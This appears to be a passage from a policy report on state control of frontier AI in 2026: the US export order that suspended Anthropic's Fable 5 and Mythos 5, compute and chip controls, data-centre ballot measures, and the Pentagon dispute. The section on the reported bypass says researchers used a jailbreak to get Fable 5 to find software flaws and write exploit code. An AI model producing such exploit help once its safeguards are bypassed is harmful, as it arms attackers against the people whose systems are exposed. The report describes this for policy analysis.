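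A licence could instead require stricter testing before the open release of more capable models and exempt weaker ones. The EU similarly exempts open models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. Such a licence would work for developers within the state's reach, but it would do little about weights published by developers abroad, which a domestic regulator can control only where someone runs them on a large scale.

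## The US export order against Anthropic's models in June 2026

In June 2026, no American statute required a developer to get a licence for an AI model. But the Commerce Department took two of the world's most capable models off the market in one evening, using powers Congress had granted it to control exports. This is the clearest recent case of a state withdrawing a frontier model.

### Executive Order 14409

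President Trump signed the order on 2 June, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review. The director of the National Security Agency would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which systems were "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and officials would help choose those partners.

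The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing, but this clause protected developers less than it seemed to. It applied only to the section on frontier models. Other parts of the order preserved all of departments' existing powers and gave nobody a right to sue over a breach. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order did not define a covered frontier model, and that the review would have gaps if major developers declined to take part.

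### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked most requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for defensive work. The government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to a person close to the company quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

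Three days later, at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Such a letter privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The Commerce Department has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The letters take effect at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation.

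Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers Lutnick cited. The Export Administration Regulations let the department require a licence if an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used the second power before.

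The order, as quoted by Bloomberg (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence before making either model available to any foreign person, anywhere, "until further notice". The requirement covered people in the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, including Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, and the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

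The models were withdrawn remarkably fast, at a time when the European Commission could not yet enforce its own recall power. But the speed depended on Anthropic obeying the order and never having published the models' weights. Anthropic also kept the weights throughout, so we can learn little from the order about how a state would take a model away from a company that wanted to keep using it.

The order also affected many people it was not aimed at. American customers lost access, although the letter did not mention them. Organisations that were using the models to find and repair flaws in their own systems lost access too. CEPA, a think tank, concluded that an order meant to prevent cyberattacks had hurt defenders. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that some European lawmakers called the order a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop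 its own AI.

### The reported bypass

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of compute. The researchers had used a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards, to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to the administration, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

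*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's case as described by David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief AI adviser. According to Sacks, officials thought the jailbreak could make Fable 5 work as a cyber weapon. He said they asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when the company refused.

Anthropic replied the same night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said it had seen the technique find only a few minor flaws that were already known. It argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to every developer would stop almost all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said this should happen through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

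Anthropic's later tests supported its position on the technical point. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could write the same exploit code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 removed very little hacking ability from the world. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but the government published no evidence against it.

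However, Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government's concern some factual support, and Anthropic itself had kept Mythos from the public because it considered the model too dangerous. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus as saying that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

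Critics also suspected revenge, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. These facts make the suspicion reasonable but do not prove it, since the government could have acted on both a real security worry and a grudge.

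### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions. According to InfoQ (2026), Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and put Fable 5 back on sale as soon as possible.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change it at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, probably because the government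 could choose who used it and wanted some of those users to have it.

The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan reports that in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises.

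Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless programming requests. It promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and a significant amount of compute for government testing and research. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. That finding is hard to reconcile with the order, which treated the old safeguards as inadequate.

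The government gained a continuing say over future models by suspending two existing ones for 18 days. A suspension was a credible threat because it put little burden on the state and was easy to reverse. Anthropic also had a lot to lose because it was preparing to sell shares to the public after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Bove points out that investors would worry about a government able to switch off the company's models at will.

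But if officials had approved Fable 5 before its release, cooperating with them did not protect Anthropic. A company that can lose its product even after passing a review has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the officials in charge and less reason to rely on the review.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Export law mostly deals with goods, software and technical knowledge that move from one country to another, but Fable 5 stayed on servers while users sent it questions and received answers. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the department might have been trying to control.

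| Object of the control | Whom it would affect | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees of Anthropic | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who obtain them | The letter did not specify any answers |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | The department had not previously treated remote use as an export |

The letter seems to have been meant to cover the broadest of these, any use at all. Mayer Brown cites three opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the department's export bureau advised that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. All three were still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if the department already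 had that power.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the "deemed exports" rule, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Fable 5's users see its answers, but not its weights, design or source code. The bureau explained in 2016 that potential access alone does not count as a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

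The department's best reply is that access to a model could let a competitor copy some of its abilities through distillation, even if nobody ever sees the weights. In distillation, a developer asks another company's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay counters by comparing models to ordinary programs. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner that version as a deemed export.

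The order's scope was also a problem, because the rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, while Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person in the world. Rozenshtein called the legal basis plausible on 15 June, before Bloomberg published the letter. The two analyses written with access to the text are more sceptical, and their arguments seem stronger.

No court had settled the question when the controls ended. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, and the department lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic had chosen to negotiate, understandably, since a lawsuit could have outlasted the model's useful life. A government may therefore be able to use a doubtful power effectively without having to defend it in court.

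### A decision by one department

Officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export bureau, told a House committee in July that an "is informed" letter does not need their agreement, and that no interagency review had taken place. According to S&P Global (2026), he would not confirm that Jassy had called the White House, but said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

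Four members of the House, two from each party, had already asked whether the department had followed a different safeguard, the 2018 Act's process of interagency review and public notice for identifying emerging technologies. In their letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, whether other models had the same ability, and what criteria the department would use to restore access.

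Another department might have raised those questions before Lutnick signed. Officials responsible for cyber defence, for example, could have warned that American defenders would lose the model too. A review would have taken time, and in a real emergency even a few days' delay could be dangerous. But Lutnick's department could have issued a short temporary order and reviewed it afterwards, as the FRONTIER Act would allow.

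### OpenAI's staged release

On the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but gave it only to a small group of partners. According to Quartz (2026), two White House offices had asked for a staggered release, and access would begin with 20 partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

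OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, and no law prevented it from releasing the model to everyone. The company also said the model's new capabilities justified a phased release. But Altman wrote publicly that the company had been planning an open launch, so the request evidently changed its plans. The administration approved a broad release on 8 July, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

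Anthropic's experience probably influenced OpenAI. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the procedure in the June executive order. By saying this in public, he was treating the voluntary review as close to an obligation.

### The unpublished framework

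The administration finished designing its review in early August and went through it with a handful of companies on 4 August, but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the framework, reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Officials from several agencies carry out the review. During the 30 days, the developer must keep the model in a secure environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access.

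Limiting employees' access is a useful idea because it covers a company's use of its own unreleased models, which most rules ignore. But the framework leaves out open models, including the Chinese ones that worry US officials. Only participating companies can see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Some firms may stay away because they don't know what they would be agreeing to, as Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported.

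Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who was allowed to read it.

### Licensing without published standards

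Critics with very different politics have called these arrangements a "de facto" licensing system. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute thinks they will be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's rules (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). The left-leaning Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it worries about favouritism. A president could secretly give one political party early access to a new model, or hold back a company's release to help a competitor in which his family had invested.

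The label is accurate for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, since Anthropic legally needed a licence to supply them to foreigners. For GPT-5.6, it describes how the government behaved more than what the law required. In both cases, an ordinary licensing system would have given the companies protections they lacked. A group that wants to open a national bank, for example, can read the requirements in advance and can go to court if the regulator later shuts the bank.

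Anthropic could not do the first of these. The letter of 12 June gave no details of the security concern. Two weeks later Lutnick wrote that there had been "significant progress" and that suitable safeguards were in place, but he did not explain what had changed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published that day, argued that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to win approval.

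Some vagueness is hard to avoid when the technology is new and publishing the government's hacking tests could help attackers. But the government could keep the tests secret and still publish how serious a jailbreak must be to justify an order, who decides, how long an order can last and how a developer can appeal. Without such rules, other developers cannot tell from Anthropic's case what they must do, and neither Congress nor a court can easily tell whether officials are treating companies equally.

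### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on frontier AI. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, sets no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains.

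The signatories met officials again on 3 December. They promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). These promises may produce better information about the companies. But they bind only the companies, and the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* observes that the accord does not explain when, how or on what grounds the government may intervene.

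## Conditions on chips, cloud services, land and electricity

The Commerce Department got Fable 5 off the market because Anthropic obeyed. If a developer refused, officials would have to stop the model from running. Models need chips, which someone has to buy, house and power, and the state can attach conditions to each of these steps.

### Why chips are easier to control than software

The usual argument for governing AI through compute comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Building AI takes data, algorithms and compute. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and share, so a government can hardly keep them from anyone. A large training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips in a building that uses a great deal of power. Whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them, and officials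 can count the chips and measure their computing power. Governments also have few companies to deal with, because a handful dominate chip design, chip manufacturing and the production of the machines that print circuits.

Sastry and colleagues also warned that controls on compute could invade privacy and concentrate power, and advised governments to leave small-scale computing alone.

The argument has weakened as training has come to need less compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, then in two years an equally capable model could be trained in the same time with about 11,000 chips at the slower rate, or 28 at the faster rate.

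Barnett notes that a few chips can run a model that took tens of thousands to train, and that the weights of the best open models take up only about a terabyte. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), open-weight models are reaching capability levels that used to require cloud-scale hardware. Many chips are also already beyond regulators' reach. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis says that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts, more than a typical nuclear reactor produces, have reached China.

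These changes matter most for preventing catastrophes, since a single copy of a dangerous model could cause one. A company's hold over a government, by contrast, usually depends on serving ministries and millions of customers every day, which takes an enormous number of chips. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres. Controls on compute should therefore stay useful against large companies for longer than against small groups with a dangerous model.

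| What the state could grant | Possible condition | How it could notice a breach | Effect of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to sell or export chips | Limits on who uses them and where | Sales records, inspections, location checks | No new chips, but installed ones keep running |
| Permission to rent out large amounts of compute | Identify large customers and keep records | Billing and usage data | Customers lose rented compute quickly |
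| Time-limited permission built into a chip | Stay within an allowance | The chip's own counter and signs of tampering | The chip slows down or stops |
| Building permits, public land and grid connections | Pay energy costs, limit water use, publish data | Meters and site visits | New sites stop, but approved ones are often protected |

### Chip exports

American companies can buy AI chips for use in the United States without a licence, but exporters need one for many destinations. Until November, the rules covered about 40 countries and companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Chinese companies could not buy the best chips but seemed free to rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) says Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers.

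The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close this gap with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of compute to a company based in China or another restricted country (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch figure cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

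The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States.

BIS relies heavily on suppliers to find breaches. Suppliers must keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns those customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre withholds this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chips already installed abroad can also come under the rule if their owner starts using them for a restricted customer. BIS cannot switch those chips off, but it can punish the owner and refuse it new ones.

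WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule departs from BIS's earlier advice on remote computing, so its legal basis is uncertain, like that of the Fable 5 order. BIS had also supported the House's remote-access bill, which has since stalled in the Senate.

The November rule formally ended the Biden administration's export control on model weights, even as the government has tightened its control on hardware. But the rule is aimed at China and does not hold American developers accountable for their own conduct. Congress could also put conditions on domestic chip purchases, for example by requiring anyone who buys very large quantities to pass outside audits. A developer that failed an audit could keep using its existing chips, so the pressure on it would grow only as competitors bought newer ones.

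### The bills in Congress

Three further bills on chips were close to passing in early December. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval they needed agreed on 3 December to include them in the annual defence bill. Congress had passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but had not yet passed this one.

- **AI Overwatch Act.** This would block sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. An earlier House version would have given Congress 30 days to block individual export licences, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.
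- **Chip Security Act.** The Commerce Department would have to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
- **Match Act.** American officials would negotiate with allies over sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and then extend US controls to foreign companies such as ASML of the Netherlands.

Nvidia has shown how much a supplier can influence such laws. In 2025, with White House support, it led the lobbying that removed an earlier chip bill from the defence package. Its position weakened in November 2026, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly resigned over a scandal involving a suspected Chinese spy, whose company was under investigation for export violations. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that sponsors of all three bills then pressed to have them included.

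### Tracking chips

A server at a known location can check roughly where a chip is by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if the reply arrives within two thousandths of a second, the chip must be within 300 kilometres. Several servers can narrow the area. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years. The accuracy is about 20 miles at best, according to a think tank's estimate in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which is enough to tell most countries apart but not to find a building.

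The chip industry's trade group said in March that the tracking requirements might be infeasible. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Representative Bill Foster, Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could meet them. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its tracking software. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips, a small part of the world's total.

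Tracking also cannot show who is using a chip, because a customer in another country can rent it remotely. Inspectors could examine the data centre's customer records, but Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the House committee's text mentions only "periodic" inspections. An operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips or alter the records before they arrive.

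### Cloud companies as record keepers

Cloud companies already collect much of the information a regulator would need. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that these companies secure their customers' models, keep records, check who large customers are and what they are doing, and cut off those who break the rules. Banks and airlines have similar duties to identify customers and refuse some of them.

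A cloud provider can see from bills and equipment logs how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how the chips are connected. Ansari reports that software trained on such data identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. A provider also cannot tell what data a model was trained on, or whether the model passed a safety test, without access to the customer's code and data.

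The Biden administration's order on AI, which President Trump revoked, included identity checks for foreign cloud customers. American companies do not need a licence to rent out compute in the United States, so Congress would have to create a licensing requirement before any regulator could revoke a licence.

A cloud provider can quickly suspend and restore an account, so a threat to suspend one is more believable than a threat to close a data centre. It would work best against developers that rent their compute, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to companies that use their own data centres, but the state would then be relying on companies such as Google to report on themselves, and would need its own inspectors. Customers could also avoid detection by dividing a large job among several providers, unless a regulator combined the providers' records.

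### The power of the compute owner

A cloud company that has to police its customers gains power over them. It can see when a competitor starts a large training run, and it can cite its legal duty as a reason to cut that competitor off. Anthropic, for example, rents compute from SpaceX, a direct competitor, and from Amazon, whose researchers wrote the report that led to the order against Fable 5. Customers cannot easily check whether these suppliers are acting in good faith.

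Providers also have a reason to be too strict. If the law punishes them for serving the wrong customer but not for refusing a lawful one, refusing is safer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*, Nvidia stopped shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand after the November rule, although the rule only requires a licence. Nvidia also told neoclouds to limit Chinese customers to 49% of their clients. The government's limit is on the amount of compute, so Nvidia added the limit on clients itself.

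Nvidia's tracking software sends its data to a cloud service Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The company has not said what will happen to customers who refuse to use the software, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. A customer can challenge a government order in court but has much less protection against a supplier that sets new terms, especially if no other supplier has comparable chips.

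A law could reduce this danger by having a public official decide whether to suspend a customer, give reasons and defend them in court. The provider would keep records and carry out the order. Its compliance staff could not share what they learned with colleagues who build or sell AI models, and it would owe damages if it used the law as an excuse to cut off a competitor. Jayapal's charters would remove one motive for abuse by barring infrastructure companies from building models.

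### Permissions built into chips

A state could also require chips to work only while they have valid permission. Each chip would have an allowance of computing operations that fell as it worked. Before the allowance ran out, the owner would ask the regulator for a renewal, which the regulator would sign with a secret digital key. The chip would check the signature before continuing. Without a renewal, it would slow down or stop. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes this as a pause button that would work even after the chips were sold.

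As with the East India Company's fixed terms, the permission would end if the regulator did nothing.

Nobody has a working version that is secure enough. One design would put up to 10,000 small security circuits on each chip, and Ansari calculates that they would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another would reduce a chip to 1% of its normal performance when its permission expired. H100s already count their operations, but their counters are designed for finding faults and would be easier to tamper with. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years for the new chips to become common. If serious work began now, the system would be in wide use between about 2032 and 2034.

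Existing chips might get a weaker version through a software update. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers this version very unlikely to withstand a hostile government, but suggests that cameras and other ways to reveal tampering could help. That may be enough for a domestic company, which is much easier to police than a foreign government's secret laboratory because inspectors can visit its data centres and its managers could go to prison for cheating.

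An official who controlled the signing key could shut down a competitor of a favoured company, and a thief who stole it could issue permissions to anyone. Other countries would be reluctant to buy chips that Washington could disable. Some designs would require several governments to approve a renewal, but nobody has built such a system, and a government that failed to respond could accidentally halt lawful work.

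### Permits, public land and electricity

Data centres need planning permission and usually a connection to the electricity grid, so local and state governments have power over them as well. Officials can measure their electricity and water use fairly easily. Slade, Stockton and colleagues report in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson* that Governor Greg Abbott of Texas paused all new data-centre connections during an energy audit.

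The federal government can set conditions as a landlord. OpenAI has joined an Ohio data-centre project that will stand partly on Department of Energy land, at a former uranium enrichment plant. A lease could require audits of the models that run there and allow the government to evict a tenant that doesn't comply. The terms OpenAI has announced call only for yearly reports on hiring, community investment, water and energy.

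Congress is also considering conditions on data centres. Crowell & Moring lists a House bill from April 2026 that would make them pay for all the energy and infrastructure they need. A Senate bill from July would make data centres' tax benefits depend on efficiency. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a broader permitting bill that includes protections for electricity customers. It had not held a final vote when Crowell & Moring wrote.

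### The ballot measures of November 2026

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other counts are slightly higher, partly because some include votes from earlier in the year. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) cites Ballotpedia's total of 47 decided measures, 46 of which favoured limits.

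Many measures capped the size of data centres, typically at 25 megawatts of power, or paused construction for a period such as 180 days. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reported that one Kansas measure put a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, which only another public vote can reverse. In Sunbury, Ohio, more than 78% of voters backed a 25-megawatt limit that blocked a planned $2 billion Amazon project, according to Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*.

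Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reported that citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures, and that 77% of voters supported restrictions. A campaign group estimated that the industry and its allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1, which suggests that the spending had little effect. However, Slade and colleagues counted only 265,967 votes across all the local measures, so the votes took place mostly in small communities that already had a reason to hold one.

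Local opposition had been disrupting projects before the election. The research group Data Center Watch found that at least 45 projects worth $68 billion were disrupted in the second quarter of 2026 (cited in Bass, 2026, *OpenAI promises greater transparency in data centre deals after backlash*). Some of these projects may only have been delayed, not cancelled.

### OpenAI's commitments

On 5 November, two days after the vote, OpenAI published a National Community Compact, in which it promised to pay the full cost of the electricity and infrastructure for its data centres, publish their water and electricity use, and avoid non-disclosure agreements with public officials. The company also promised financial guarantees to protect other electricity customers if it cancelled a project, and asked governments to write similar commitments into law.

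The vote may have had little to do with the timing of the compact. OpenAI says it had worked on the compact for months, and it had already promised in January that its Stargate sites would not raise local electricity prices, according to Semafor's *OpenAI vows not to increase consumers’ energy prices* (2026). But opposition had been growing all year, and other technology companies made similar promises, so public pressure probably influenced the companies.

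The compact covers only future sites that OpenAI both owns and operates, The Indian Express reported. This leaves out the rented compute that OpenAI mostly uses now. The promises concern the sites' effects on their neighbours and don't limit what OpenAI does with its models, how it lobbies or what terms it offers governments.

### Where local leverage ends

Refusing projects has so far given communities power over where companies build and on what terms, but little over how those companies otherwise behave. Voters were mostly concerned about electricity, water, land and having a say. A town that wanted more would have trouble getting it, because a company can usually build somewhere else. American courts also require any land or money a town demands in return for a building permit to relate to the project's effects.

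Refusing to approve new data centres can even help the largest compute owners. State law often protects projects that already have approval, and National Law Review predicts that existing data centres will face less new competition and perhaps charge higher rents. A town that rejects an Amazon data centre might therefore make Amazon's other data centres more valuable.

States have more leverage because they can close a much larger area to construction. Slade and colleagues count six winning candidates for governor who support moratoriums on data centres, including Gina Hinojosa in Texas. A governor with that power could demand concessions in return for ending a moratorium, such as outside audits or guaranteed service to public agencies. These conditions would need a clear basis in state law, and the state would have to be willing to lose the investment.

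### Surveillance, relocation and sunk investment

Monitoring compute could let governments and cloud companies spy on ordinary users. Restricting the monitoring to very large customers, and to how much compute they use rather than what they write, would address most of this concern today. The 750-chip limit in the export rule would not affect an ordinary business. But as training gets cheaper, a regulator worried about dangerous models would have to lower the limit and watch more people, while one concerned only with the political power of large companies could leave it high.

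Strict rules could also drive construction abroad. Heim and colleagues think that oversight through cloud companies will work only if many countries adopt it. The United States can apply its chip rules abroad because companies everywhere want American-designed chips, but smaller countries lack this advantage. Even the American advantage could shrink if the rules led other countries to develop their own chips.

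Investors complain instead that a finished data centre exposes them to the hold-up problem that Crocker and Masten described. Officials can reduce this risk by stating conditions before construction and giving existing sites time to adapt. Hold-up can also work the other way. If a utility builds power lines for a data centre that never opens, households can end up paying for them, so OpenAI's promised financial guarantees are useful.

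The November chip rule does a poor job of reassuring investors. It gives data centres 90 days to get a licence for existing customers, but BIS also claims that renting restricted chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. Companies that relied on BIS's earlier advice now have to worry about being punished for business they thought was lawful.

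## The state as customer and shareholder

A government can influence an AI company without regulating it. As a customer, it can refuse to buy unless the company accepts its terms. As a shareholder, it can vote on who runs the company, and special rights may let it block certain decisions. Each relationship can also give the company influence over the government, because a ministry may depend on its supplier, and a treasury that owns shares loses money when their price falls.

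### The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

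In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with information about Americans. It also offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. A buyer this large can set a rule for much of an industry without a vote in Congress.

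The same month, an Anthropic executive asked another Pentagon supplier about Claude's role in a military operation overseas. Anthropic gave the court media reports that identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, but officials said the question made them doubt whether they could rely on Claude.

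Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The second threat implied that the military could not do without Claude, even though the first treated it as a danger to the military. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

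The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this covered Amazon and Google, which have military contracts and supply most of Anthropic's compute.

### Two laws and two rulings

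In early March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws. Anthropic was the first American company to receive that label publicly, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026). The two laws define the risk differently, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
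|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
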